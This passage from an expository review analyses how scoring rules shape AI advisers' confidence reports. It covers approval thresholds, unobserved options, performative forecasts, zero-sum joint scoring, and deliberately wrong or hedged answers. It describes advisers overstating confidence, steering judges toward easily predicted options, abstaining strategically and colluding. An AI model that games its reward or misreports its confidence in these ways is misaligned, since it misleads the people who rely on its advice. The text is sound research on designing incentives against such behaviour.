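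The deduction may also make the forecaster prefer to say nothing. If the forecaster expects the mayor to hire the hall anyway, the forecaster can get the full 0.09 by staying silent. To guarantee a forecast, the mayor may have to add a payment as large as the biggest difference any decision could make to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose stake is small, whose interests match the decision maker's, or whom the decision maker can require to answer.

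The mayor also has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. Boutilier shows that if she knows the value of each decision only to within *δ*, the forecaster can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting, or *δ* if she always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Under the Brier score, a gain of *δ* can offset the expected score lost by a misreport of up to √*δ*, so an uncertainty of 0.01 allows an error as large as ten percentage points. The harm to the mayor is smaller than this suggests, because such an error changes her decision only when the true belief is near her threshold, where the two options are worth nearly the same to her.

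### Why the approval rule cannot be a straight line

Unlike Boutilier's decision maker, who can adjust what the expert receives, a judge of AI advice often can't change the adviser's rewards, because the developer fixed them during training. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask what such a judge can achieve by choosing only the approval rule.

In their model, an adviser proposes an action and reports a probability *r* that it will succeed. The adviser's belief is *p*, and the judge approves with probability *q*(*r*). Let *v* be the value of approval to the adviser, measured in units of its score. Under the Brier score, the adviser chooses *r* to maximise

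*v* × *q*(*r*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The judge announces the rule in advance and wants to approve exactly those proposals that are worth the risk. If a success is worth 3 to the judge, a failure −2 and a rejection 0, approving breaks even when the probability of success is 0.4. Someone also has to check whether the claim was true even after a rejection, which is easy for software tests but not for many other decisions.

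The gentlest rule that responds to the report is a straight line, for example approving with probability *r*. With *v* = 0.09, every adviser then does best to report 0.045 more than it believes, except close to certainty, where the report cannot go above 1. This distortion is mild, and a reader who knows about it can subtract it. But the rule is bad at separating the advisers the judge should approve from those it should reject. An adviser that believes 20% gets approval 24.5% of the time and one that believes 80% gets it 84.5% of the time, whereas the judge wants to reject the first and approve the second every time.

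No other straight line does better. If the rule gives a report below 0.4 any chance of approval, an adviser with that belief can get that chance by reporting it honestly. So a judge that wants to reject every bad proposal must give no chance of approval to any report below 0.4. A straight line that is zero for all those reports is zero everywhere, so it approves nothing. Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that a straight line is never the judge's best rule, provided that *v* is not too large.

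Any rule that sorts advisers correctly makes some of them overstate. If the judge gave full approval to reports just above 0.4, advisers with beliefs just below 0.4 would send those reports too, since they would lose almost nothing in score. Full approval can therefore start only at a report so high that an adviser at the break-even point would gain nothing by sending it. Advisers whose beliefs fall between 0.4 and that report deserve approval but can get it only by overstating. Lovén and Tarkoma call this miscalibration, meaning that the report differs from the belief.

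### Raising the bar

In Lovén and Tarkoma's running example, the break-even probability is 0.4 and approval is worth 0.09. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so an adviser will overstate by up to 0.3 to win approval.

A judge who ignores this and approves every report of at least 0.4 also approves every adviser whose belief is 0.1 or more. An adviser that believes 0.2 loses 0.04 in expected score by reporting 0.4 but gains 0.09 from approval. If the judge raises the threshold to 0.7, an adviser at 0.4 is indifferent between reporting honestly and overstating. Advisers above 0.4 get approval, while those below it prefer to report honestly and be rejected.

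| Adviser's belief | With the bar at 0.4 | With the bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Reports 0.05, rejected | Reports 0.05, rejected |
| 0.20 | Reports 0.40, approved | Reports 0.20, rejected |
| 0.39 | Reports 0.40, approved | Reports 0.39, rejected |
| 0.41 | Reports 0.41, approved | Reports 0.70, approved |
| 0.60 | Reports 0.60, approved | Reports 0.70, approved |
| 0.80 | Reports 0.80, approved | Reports 0.80, approved |

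If advisers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a judge with the payoffs above would average 0.9 per proposal by approving exactly the right ones. Setting the bar at 0.4 yields only 0.675, a quarter less, while setting it at 0.7 yields the full 0.9. The judge loses nothing from the overstatement at 0.7, even though every adviser whose belief is between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7.

The best reply to the objection is that the judge can predict the overstatement and allow for it without removing it, much as an employer might discount glowing references. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this reply holds for every strictly proper score. The right bar for approval is the report at which a break-even adviser would lose as much expected score by misreporting as it would gain from approval. The judge can set this bar without knowing how many proposals are good or bad.

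The judge doesn't need a sharp cut-off either. In the example, the chance of approval could rise in a straight line from zero at 0.55 to certainty at 0.7 and sort advisers just as well. But it can't rise more slowly, because advisers just above 0.4 would then report less than 0.7 and sometimes miss approval. If the rise is only slightly too slow, the loss is tiny, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

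The model assumes a fixed proposal, but an adviser can also clear the bar by changing what it proposes. An adviser that is 50% sure of a valuable software change could instead propose a trivial one that it is 75% sure of, and report that confidence honestly. Lovén and colleagues describe this as giving up helpfulness to keep both calibration and freedom to act. A higher bar makes such substitutions more attractive, and the judge's gains in the example don't account for them.

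### What the judge has to know

The raised bar is right only if approval is worth a specific amount, *v*, to the adviser. With a break-even point of 0.4, the Brier score requires a bar at 0.4 + √*v*, so the judge needs to know *v*. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the judge doesn't choose *v*, which depends on the adviser's training, and may be able to estimate it only roughly.

The judge loses little by moderately misjudging what approval is worth to advisers. Suppose the judge sets the bar at 0.7. If approval is worth 0.04, advisers overstate their confidence by at most 0.2, and the judge wrongly rejects proposals when the adviser's belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. If approval is worth 0.16, the judge wrongly approves proposals when the adviser's belief is between 0.3 and 0.4. If beliefs are spread evenly, the judge loses less than 3% of the possible gain in either case, because the wrongly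 decided proposals are close to break-even.

A large mistake loses much more of the gain, and the raised bar is particularly unfair to honest advisers. An adviser that cares only about its score reports 0.65 when it believes 0.65, and a judge using the bar of 0.7 turns down its proposal, even though 0.65 is well above break-even. Using that bar with such advisers loses a quarter of the gain, exactly as much as using the bar of 0.4 with advisers that value approval at 0.09. The judge can't make exceptions for advisers that seem honest, because others could then send the same report.

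Advisers may also differ in how much they value approval, or one adviser may value it more for some proposals than for others. The bar should be at 0.6 if the adviser values approval at 0.04, and at 0.8 if the adviser values it at 0.16, so no single bar sorts proposals correctly in both cases.

The model suggests a way for a judge to estimate the value of approval, *v*. With the bar at 0.7, advisers whose confidence is below 0.4 report it honestly and are rejected, and nobody reports anything between 0.4 and 0.7. The width of that gap is √*v*, so a judge who sees enough reports could measure it and adjust the bar. This works only if the advisers all value approval equally and respond to the bar as the model predicts. Lovén and Tarkoma's model covers only a single interaction, so it leaves out the possibility that an adviser might misreport to influence where the judge sets the next bar.

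If approval is worth too much, no bar works. An adviser with confidence 0.4 that reports certainty loses 0.6² = 0.36 in expected Brier score compared with reporting 0.4. Once approval is worth more than that, some advisers below 0.4 will claim certainty, and the judge can't set the bar higher than 1. If approval is worth 0.49, every adviser from 0.3 up clears even a bar of 1, and if it is worth 1, every adviser does.

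Lovén and Tarkoma show that the judge can restore exact sorting by approving only some of the proposals whose advisers claim certainty. At a value of 0.49, the judge would approve 73% of them at random, since 0.36/0.49 is about 0.73. An adviser at 0.4 is then indifferent again, but the judge rejects more than a quarter of the good proposals. In the example with evenly spread beliefs, the judge would average 0.66 with this lottery and 0.875 by approving everyone who claims certainty, so exact sorting can do the judge more harm than the bad approvals it prevents. Lovén and Tarkoma's proof that the lottery is best covers only rules that reject nearly every bad proposal.

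The limit of 0.36 comes from the Brier score. The log score has no such limit, so some bar always works, but it may be very high. For a break-even point of 0.4, the bar is about 94% if approval is worth 1 nat and about 99% if it is worth 2 nats. With the 99% bar, almost every adviser that deserves approval reports about 99%.

A developer who controls the training reward can do better by giving the score more weight. If the score counts four times as much, the value of approval in the example falls from 0.09 to 0.0225 and the right bar falls from 0.7 to 0.55. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest this for high-stakes uses. It may reduce accuracy somewhat, given the trade-off that Wang and colleagues found in training.

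### Other readers of the number

The judge in the example needs only a yes or a no. Lovén and Tarkoma accept that their reply fails when someone else uses the number itself, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium. Averaging reports from several advisers doesn't help if they all overstate for the same reason.

Suppose a second team will install the software change only if it is at least 60% likely to work. It sees a report of 0.7, which an adviser gave to meet the first judge's approval threshold. If beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 are equally common, changes with such reports work 55% of the time, so the second team should reject them all. Some are 69% likely to work and others 41%, but the team can't tell them apart because every adviser reported the same number. Knowing the approval rule lets a reader correct the average but not recover the individual beliefs.

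Detecting the overstatement from a track record takes many outcomes, of the order of 1/*d*² for an inflation of size *d*. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use in their proof, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.1 with a 5% risk of each kind of error, and about 60,000 are enough for an inflation of 0.01. The reports of 0.7 in the example average 0.15 too high, which about 270 outcomes would be enough to detect. But those outcomes would not identify the adviser that believed 41%, since each proposal succeeds or fails only once.

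### Ways to recover honest reports

A judge could make the score proper again by keeping approval independent of the report, but then the report would not help the judge decide what to approve.

A more useful separation uses two systems. One proposes the action and gains from approval, while the other states the probability and gains only from accuracy. The judge can then use the honest bar of 0.4. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works if the second system knows as much about the proposal as the first. That condition is hard to meet. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier, for instance, did worse on unfamiliar questions than the adviser they scored directly. The second system's errors also lead directly to bad approvals, roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. The separation could fail too if one model plays both roles and carries a habit of seeking approval from one to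 the other, which the proof assumes does not happen.

Boutilier's solution, compensation, keeps a single adviser and subtracts from its score exactly what it gains from approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every mechanism that elicits honest reports in their setting is equivalent to a proper score minus this amount. Where raising the approval threshold works, compensation doesn't improve the judge's decisions, so it is worth using only if other people need the adviser's honest confidence.

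The charge has to equal the value of approval. If approval is worth 0.09 and the charge is 0.08, the adviser still gains 0.01 from approval and will overstate its confidence by up to 0.1 to get it. If the charge is 0.10, advisers whose confidence is between 0.4 and 0.5 will understate it to avoid approval. A developer can subtract the charge from the reward during training, but a judge who meets the finished system has no reward to subtract it from, as Lovén and Tarkoma point out.

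Comparing several advisers helps mainly with detection. If all of them inflate their reports equally, their average report could equally have come from honest advisers with better proposals. But a raised approval threshold leaves a visible cluster of reports at exactly 0.7, which honest reports would not produce. To use that evidence, the judge must know roughly how honest reports would be distributed, the advisers' errors must be independent, and detection must have consequences. The cluster shows that some advisers overstated but not which ones, since an adviser that believed 0.7 would send the same report. Compensating several experts also requires a larger subsidy, which generally grows in proportion to their number in Boutilier's version, where each expert may revise the forecast in turn.

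An easier remedy is to keep the bar secret. Boutilier notes that an expert who is unsure of the decision rule has less reason to misreport. If an adviser thought the bar equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its chance of approval would rise in proportion to its report, and if approval were worth 0.09 to it, it would overstate by only 0.045. A judge who knew this could set the real bar at 0.445 and sort correctly. The bar would probably not stay secret during training, though, because a model that sees thousands of approvals and rejections can learn where it is.

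Lovén and colleagues also consider enforcement, in which a verifier blocks any report that differs from the adviser's belief. This assumes that the verifier can find out what the adviser believes, and a judge with access to such a verifier would hardly need the report. In their version, the adviser must also pass proposals below the bar to someone competent to handle them, which takes up that person's time.

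### What experiments have tested

These are mathematical results about an adviser that maximises a known reward. The closest experiment only partly shows whether trained models behave that way.

Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and generated up to 32 answers to each. They took the average probability the model had given to an answer's words as its confidence in that answer. A program picked the answer with the highest payoff. The payoff was a bonus for confidence above a threshold, minus a Brier penalty. They varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus and the height of the threshold, and repeated each combination five times, for 540 runs in all.

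Without a bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with taking the first. With the largest bonus, weighted four times as heavily as the penalty, the selected answers' Brier penalty was 41% higher than without a bonus. The selected answers also clustered just above the bar. On tasks where the model succeeded less than 70% of the time and the bar was at 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of first answers. Two other models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, showed the same pattern, although the tendency for larger bonuses to produce more inflation was weaker.

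The experiment confirms that the combined payoff favours overconfident answers, but this result was likely from the start, because a program selected the answers using a formula with a bonus for confidence. The program also had data on which answers were correct. No model learned from the payoff or chose its own report. Lovén and colleagues had first asked the model to state its confidence in words, but the stated confidence was 100% in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest, which left too little variation to study.

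Training could turn out differently, because a model has to learn that overstatement increases its reward. With a strict approval threshold at 0.7, an adviser whose actual confidence is 0.5 gains no approval by reporting 0.55 or 0.6, and loses a little of its score. Lovén and colleagues point out that a learning method that tries only small changes can therefore stay at the honest report, even though reporting 0.7 would earn more reward. A gradual approval rule rewards even small overstatements, so honesty should be less stable under it. If so, judges whose approval rises gradually with stated confidence, as people's probably does, may produce more overstatement in practice than a strict threshold would.

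A direct test would train the adviser on both rewards. Researchers could start from a Brier-trained model like those of Damani and colleagues and add a fixed bonus whenever its stated confidence reaches a bar, while still scoring answers whose confidence falls below it. They would vary the bonus from zero to above 0.36, and compare a bar at 0.4 with a bar at 0.4 plus the square root of the bonus. They could approximate the adviser's belief with the confidence that a copy trained without the bonus reports for the same answers.

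If the theory describes trained models, reports should cluster at the bar, with a gap below it as wide as the square root of the bonus. The raised bar should also approve nearly the same answers as a bar of 0.4 would if the reports were honest. If the model reported its belief regardless of the bonus, the objection would matter less in practice than in theory. A model that claimed 100% wherever the bar was set would be a worse result, because the judge could not correct for its overstatement by moving the bar. The same experiment could include a second model that earns only the Brier score and reports its confidence in the first model's answers. This would show how much accuracy the judge loses by separating the two roles.

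## The objection that advice changes what happens and what is observed

An adviser with no interest in approval can still gain by misleading the judge, because its report may affect which event is scored or how likely that event is. The proof that honesty maximises the expected score assumes that the report does neither. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast can influence the predicted event. Advice fits that assumption badly, because its purpose is to influence what the judge does.

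### When nobody observes the rejected option

A judge has two candidate fixes for a bug and can deploy only one. Option A works with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The adviser's estimates match these probabilities, and it receives a Brier penalty on its forecast for whichever fix the judge deploys. If it reports both estimates honestly, the judge deploys A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If it instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the judge deploys B and the expected penalty is 0.09.

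The lie improves the adviser's score by 0.15, and nobody discovers it because nobody deploys A. The adviser even appears perfectly calibrated, because the deployed fixes it rates at 10% work 10% of the time.

The adviser doesn't always want the worse option. If the better one works with probability *a* and the worse one with probability *b*, the difference between their expected penalties is

*a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*) = (*a* − *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*).

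The adviser can therefore expect a higher score from talking down the better option whenever the two options' chances of success add up to less than 100%. With chances of 95% and 50%, the adviser and the judge both prefer the first option. They disagree when even the better option is unlikely to succeed, because the worse option's failure is then easier to predict than the better option's outcome.

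Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that other scoring rules share the Brier score's flaw. Their result, as Hudson recounts in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), concerns a judge that always takes the option that looks best. With such a judge, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the judge takes the option it would really prefer and that a single adviser reports honestly on that option.

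A market of several experts has the same problem. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, experts bet on what would happen under each option, and the organiser cancels the bets on the rejected options. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert earns nothing by being honest, because the manager hires B and the market was already right about B. But the expert can pretend that B is incompetent, get A hired and collect the reward for correcting A's figure.

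### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty the single best policy for experts if and only if the decision maker gives every option a nonzero chance of being chosen, whatever the experts report. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability it gave to the option it chose.

The same method works for a single adviser. Let the judge deploy the fix that looks better 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest adviser's expected penalty is

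0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.33,

which is the sum of the penalties it would expect if the judge tested both fixes. If it reports 5% for A, its expected penalty on A rises by 0.55², to 0.5425, and the total rises to 0.6325. The probabilities cancel out, so the lie costs 0.3025 however rarely the judge tries A. Random choice without the division would not be enough here. The lie would then lower the expected penalty from about 0.23 to 0.11.

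A later paper, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), compares the judge to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones rarely marked.

The less often the judge tries an action, the larger the penalty must be. If the judge tries A 5% of the time and A works, the lying adviser's penalty is 0.9025/0.05, or about 18. If the judge tries A once in a thousand times, the penalty is about 900. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that arbitrarily small probabilities would require arbitrarily large amounts of training data, since a model can't learn from a penalty it almost never receives.

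The judge must also sometimes take an option that it believes is worse. In the example, this lowers the success rate only from 60% to 57.5%. That is a small loss if the worse fix merely fails, but a much more serious one if the worse option might delete a customer's data or give a patient the wrong drug. A judge who drew such an option would have good reason to refuse it, and an adviser who expected a refusal would have no reason to be honest about that option. Chen and colleagues concede that no manager would credibly commit to hiring the slower developer. The method is much better suited to training in a sandbox, where bad choices do little harm, than to advice on dangerous decisions.

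### Giving the adviser a stake in success

The judge doesn't have to choose at random if the adviser has a stake in the outcome. For a decision with one good and one bad outcome, Othman and Sandholm found rules that lead a single adviser to reveal the best option and its true chance of success. The impossibility result doesn't apply to these rules because they treat the two outcomes differently.

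Damani and colleagues' training reward, which combines correctness with the Brier penalty, has this property. An honest adviser expects a reward of 0.36 if the judge deploys A and 0.01 if the judge deploys B.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* explains why such rules work by comparing them to shares in the judge's project. For example, a share could pay a dollar if the deployed fix works, and the adviser could buy up to one share in small fractions, at a price that rises steadily from zero to a dollar. An adviser that gives A a 60% chance of working will keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents, which reveals its belief. It expects a profit of 18 cents if A is deployed, but only half a cent if B is. Damani and colleagues' reward is this scheme with the payoffs doubled.

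The adviser's stake in success has to be large enough compared with the score. If the Brier penalty counts more than about 3.3 times as much as success, the adviser in the example again prefers B. This limits how far giving the score more weight, one of the remedies for approval-seeking, can be taken. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the adviser with the outcome's value to the judge, plus an accuracy score too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two options.

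A more serious limit is on what the judge can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, if the judge always follows the advice, a single adviser can be given a strict incentive to reveal the best option and its expected value, but nothing more. A judge who also wants to know how long each fix will take to install could reward accurate predictions of the time, but this would give the adviser a reason to recommend fixes with predictable timetables, even if they were less likely to work. The judge must also be able to put a value on the result, which is easy for a passing test but hard for a policy or a medical treatment.

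### When the forecast moves the outcome

A report can also change the probability that it describes. Researchers call this performative prediction. Imagine that an adviser publicly forecasts whether volunteers will finish a piece of open-source software, and that a more confident forecast attracts more volunteers. A report of *r* leads to a probability of success

*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*r*.

The only report that comes true is 0.5, since it produces a probability of exactly 0.5. But the expected Brier penalty is

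(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.2*r*(1 − *r*),

which is highest at that report.

| Report | Resulting chance of success | Penalty for misreporting | Penalty from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

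The score now rewards overconfidence. Claiming certainty adds a penalty of 0.04 for misreporting, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the penalty from uncertainty by 0.09. The adviser scores equally well by forecasting certain success or certain failure, although anyone who wants the software would much prefer the forecast of success. The log score's unlimited penalty for false certainty reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. The best reports under that score are about 84%, which produces a 70% chance of success, and 16%, which produces a 30% chance.

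Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this is the normal situation. They call a report honest if it equals the adviser's belief about the outcome once the report is public. For every strictly proper score, there are cases where the only honest report is not the best one. If the way outcomes respond to reports varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never honest, unless it lies at the edge of the scale.

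As with an adviser that gains from approval, the score barely penalises a small exaggeration, so even a slight gain outweighs the penalty. Here the adviser gains because exaggerating makes the outcome more predictable. This gain disappears only if the outcome doesn't respond to the report or if the score for an honest report is flat at that probability. The Brier score is flat at 50%, but in the example that makes honesty the worst report.

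The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the report. Suppose that each extra point in the report adds 0.3 points to the chance of success, and that 60% is the honest report. The adviser then minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting 67.5%, which makes the chance of success 62.25%. This lowers the expected penalty by only about 0.002, so a fairly small competing incentive could remove the reason to exaggerate. If each extra point in the report adds more than half a point to the chance of success, the adviser minimizes its expected penalty by reporting either 0% or 100%.

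### When a score can reward honest forecasts

For yes-or-no questions, if the adviser's influence has a known limit, the designer can choose a score that makes the report that scores highest on average as close to honest as the designer likes. An honest adviser's expected score forms a curve whose slope determines how much the adviser gains by moving the outcome and whose curvature determines how much it loses by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, which keeps the slope small relative to the curvature everywhere.

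The stakes then vary enormously across the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a human expert might have to be offered millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near one half. A model trained on such a score might never learn to forecast well where the stakes are low. They prove that every score with the same guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the adviser's influence when that influence is small.

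They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, with 948 randomly generated responses. The average distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. The simulations assumed an ideal forecaster, so they measure the incentive and not the behaviour of any trained model.

Honest reports can also be harmful. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the actual chance of a run once published. The Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since both have an expected penalty of 0.09, even though publishing the 90% forecast will probably ruin the bank.

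### Removing the reward for influence

Another remedy is to stop the adviser from gaining by its influence. A developer can record the outcomes that followed one set of forecasts, treat them as fixed, and train the next set to match them. In the software example, a first report of 90% produces a 74% chance of success, so the next report is 74%. That produces a 64.4% chance, and the reports gradually approach 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. The honest forecast they reach depends on where they start, so training might still settle on the bank run, but the model isn't rewarded for moving towards it.

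In ordinary training on past events, a model's forecasts can't change the outcomes it is scored on. Hudson lists ways an incentive to influence outcomes could return. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever model scored best in use. Reinforcement learning on live questions would directly reward influencing outcomes if people saw the forecasts and acted on them.

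The judge could also score only the misreporting and leave out the uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the first part when the same forecast applies to several cases. If the adviser reports *r* and a share *s* of *n* cases succeed, the penalty is

(*r* − *s*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for chance. On average, the penalty equals the squared gap between the report and the probability it produced, so in the software example a report of 50% has an expected penalty of zero and a report of 100% has one of 0.04. The penalty also removes the reason to talk down option A in the earlier example, though it gives no reason to be honest about an option that nobody tries. Two cases are enough in principle, but a one-off decision provides only one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and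 constructs a simple class of scores that discourage manipulation.

### Asking what would follow from each action

If a forecast changes the outcome only through what people do in response, the adviser can forecast the outcome of each response separately. In Boeken and colleagues' example of an epidemic, a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low, while a forecast of few leads it to do nothing, and infections soar. Both forecasts turn out wrong, but the adviser can correctly say that infections will be high without distancing and low with it.

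The conditions have to cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant would be best for lunch but does not specify the dish, so the forecast can still affect the outcome by changing what the professor orders.

Conditional forecasts remove the second problem but bring back the first, since the government will observe the outcome of only one of the two policies. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't guarantee honest conditional forecasts in general, even when the forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of policy.

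### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rule uses at least two advisers. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two advisers, a Brier penalty and a true probability *p* for the chosen option, the first adviser's expected score is

(*r*₂ − *p*)² − (*r*₁ − *p*)².

Both advisers incur the same penalty from uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), so it cancels out, and neither can gain just by steering the judge to a more predictable option.

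The judge also follows an optimistic rule, believing the more favourable forecast for each option. If both advisers say that A has a 5% chance, the judge deploys B and both score zero. If one of them told the truth about A instead, the judge would deploy A, and the honest adviser would expect to gain 0.55², or 0.3025, while the other would expect to lose the same amount. If one adviser exaggerates and says that B has a 90% chance, the judge deploys B, and that adviser expects to lose 0.64 to an honest opponent.

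Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report, the judge takes its preferred option and all the advisers report honestly on it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Advisers have no reason to lie about the other options, but only a weak reason to be accurate. A judge who wants reliable forecasts for several options can choose at random among only those it is willing to risk. This improves on Chen and colleagues' method, which must give every option, even a dangerous one, some chance of being chosen.

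The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, an adviser can gain by steering the judge towards questions on which it knows more than its opponent. Suppose both advisers think A has a 60% chance, but the first thinks B has a 55% chance and the second thinks it has a 20% chance. If both are honest, the judge deploys A and both expect to score zero. If the first says 61% for B, the judge deploys B, and the first expects to gain 0.35² − 0.06², or about 0.12. If the second thought B had a 0% chance, the first would expect to gain by saying 61% even if it thought B had only a 31% chance.

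The optimistic rule also makes honest mistakes more harmful, because the judge acts on whichever adviser most overrates an option. Averaging the forecasts reduces this harm, and Hudson's guarantee still holds when two forecasts are averaged. Two advisers that colluded could mislead the judge without lowering their combined score, since their scores always add up to zero.

Hudson tested the rule with small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated judge tended to choose the actions that looked best. Training deliberately rewarded the networks for any effect their forecasts had on the judge's choice. With an ordinary score, the networks became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions dropped sharply and the judge's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the judge's results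 improved. In a second experiment, zero-sum training reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. It worked faster than training without any reward for influence, as long as the two competing forecasts differed.

The experiments support the claim that subtracting an opponent's score removes the reward for steering. They provide less evidence about differences in knowledge, because the opponents were versions of the same network with some units randomly switched off to make them disagree. The experiments didn't use language models, and the actions had no consequences outside the simulation.

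A simpler way to use two advisers is to split their roles. One recommends an option and earns a share of the result. The other forecasts what will happen if the judge follows the recommendation, and its forecast is graded with a Brier score. The forecaster has no say in the choice, so it has no reason to steer the judge. This works even when the two advisers have different information, but it requires the judge to put a value on the result. Hudson objects that specifying a judge's values is hard, and that an outcome may alter those values or the judge's ability to report them honestly. But the judge has to evaluate only the outcome that occurs, whereas under the joint rule it must compare whole sets of possible outcomes before acting. Splitting the roles seems the better choice for a software fix. The joint rule is more useful when the judge can tell which prospect it prefers but not by how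 much.

### Which advice has these problems

| Question put to the adviser | Can the report decide whether anyone checks it? | Can the report change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in a story, or whether a proof is valid | No, if there is an answer key | No |
| Whether a program passes tests that run on every candidate | No | No |
| Whether it will rain tomorrow | No | No |
| Which of two fixes to deploy | Yes, if only one goes live | Hardly |
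| Which treatment a patient should have | Yes | Yes, if staff give more or less care because of it |
| Whether a bank will suffer a run | No | Yes |
| Whether volunteers will finish a project | No | Yes |

Advisers in the debate and consultancy experiments, and in most of the training experiments, couldn't change the answers or prevent anyone from checking them. The successful results with Brier penalties therefore apply most directly to advice about facts.

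The first problem can arise even with a settled fact if the developer checks only the claims that the judge accepts. A rejected claim then goes unchecked, like a fix that is never deployed, so an adviser can avoid a penalty by persuading the judge to reject a claim that the adviser finds hard to assess. The developer can prevent this by choosing which claims to check at random or before seeing the reports.

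The second problem depends on the size of the audience. If each extra percentage point in the reported probability moves the true probability by only 0.02 points, an adviser that is scored with the Brier score and reports 90% will be less than one percentage point from the true probability. A private adviser to one depositor has about that much influence on a bank, or less. But if the same model advises most of the bank's depositors, its forecast could decide whether the bank survives.

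## The objection that advisers will hedge, abstain or answer wrongly on purpose

An adviser that has no influence over the outcome and gains nothing from approval can still raise its score in ways that make its advice worse. It can give an answer it knows is wrong and truthfully report no confidence in that answer. It can stay silent whenever a forecast would lower its average. It can also shade its probabilities towards 50% to avoid large penalties.

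The judge may not be able to tell hedging or strategic abstention from honest uncertainty, because it can't see what the adviser believes. An adviser that says 60% may believe 60%, and one that declines to answer may not know the answer. But a developer can work out from the scoring rule whether hedging, abstaining or answering wrongly on purpose would ever score higher than giving the best answer with honest confidence.

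### Wrong answers on purpose

An adviser that honestly reports confidence *p* in its answer has an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at 60% confidence but zero at both 100% and 0%. If only the Brier penalty counts, an answer the adviser knows is wrong therefore scores as well as one it knows is right, and is much easier to find. The software adviser can avoid its expected penalty of 0.24 by submitting an empty file and reporting a 0% chance that it will pass the tests.

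A weather forecaster doesn't have this option, because the forecaster doesn't choose the claim. The problem arises when the same reward trains both the answer and the confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided it by treating the answer as fixed and training only the confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan and colleagues, July 2026) identifies the rewards under which an adviser never gains by misreporting its confidence or by answering worse than it can. Let *f*(*r*) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence *r*, and *g*(*r*) the reward for a wrong one. The rewards have this property if and only if they meet three conditions.

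1. The ratios *f*′(*r*)/(*r* − 1) and *g*′(*r*)/*r* are equal at every confidence between 0 and 1. This balances the two rewards so that they can favour an honest report.
2. That common ratio is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

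If the ratio is always negative, honesty and full effort are strictly better than the alternatives. The third condition applies only at zero confidence because the danger is greatest there. An honest adviser's expected reward changes with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), and the second condition ensures that this rate never falls as confidence rises.

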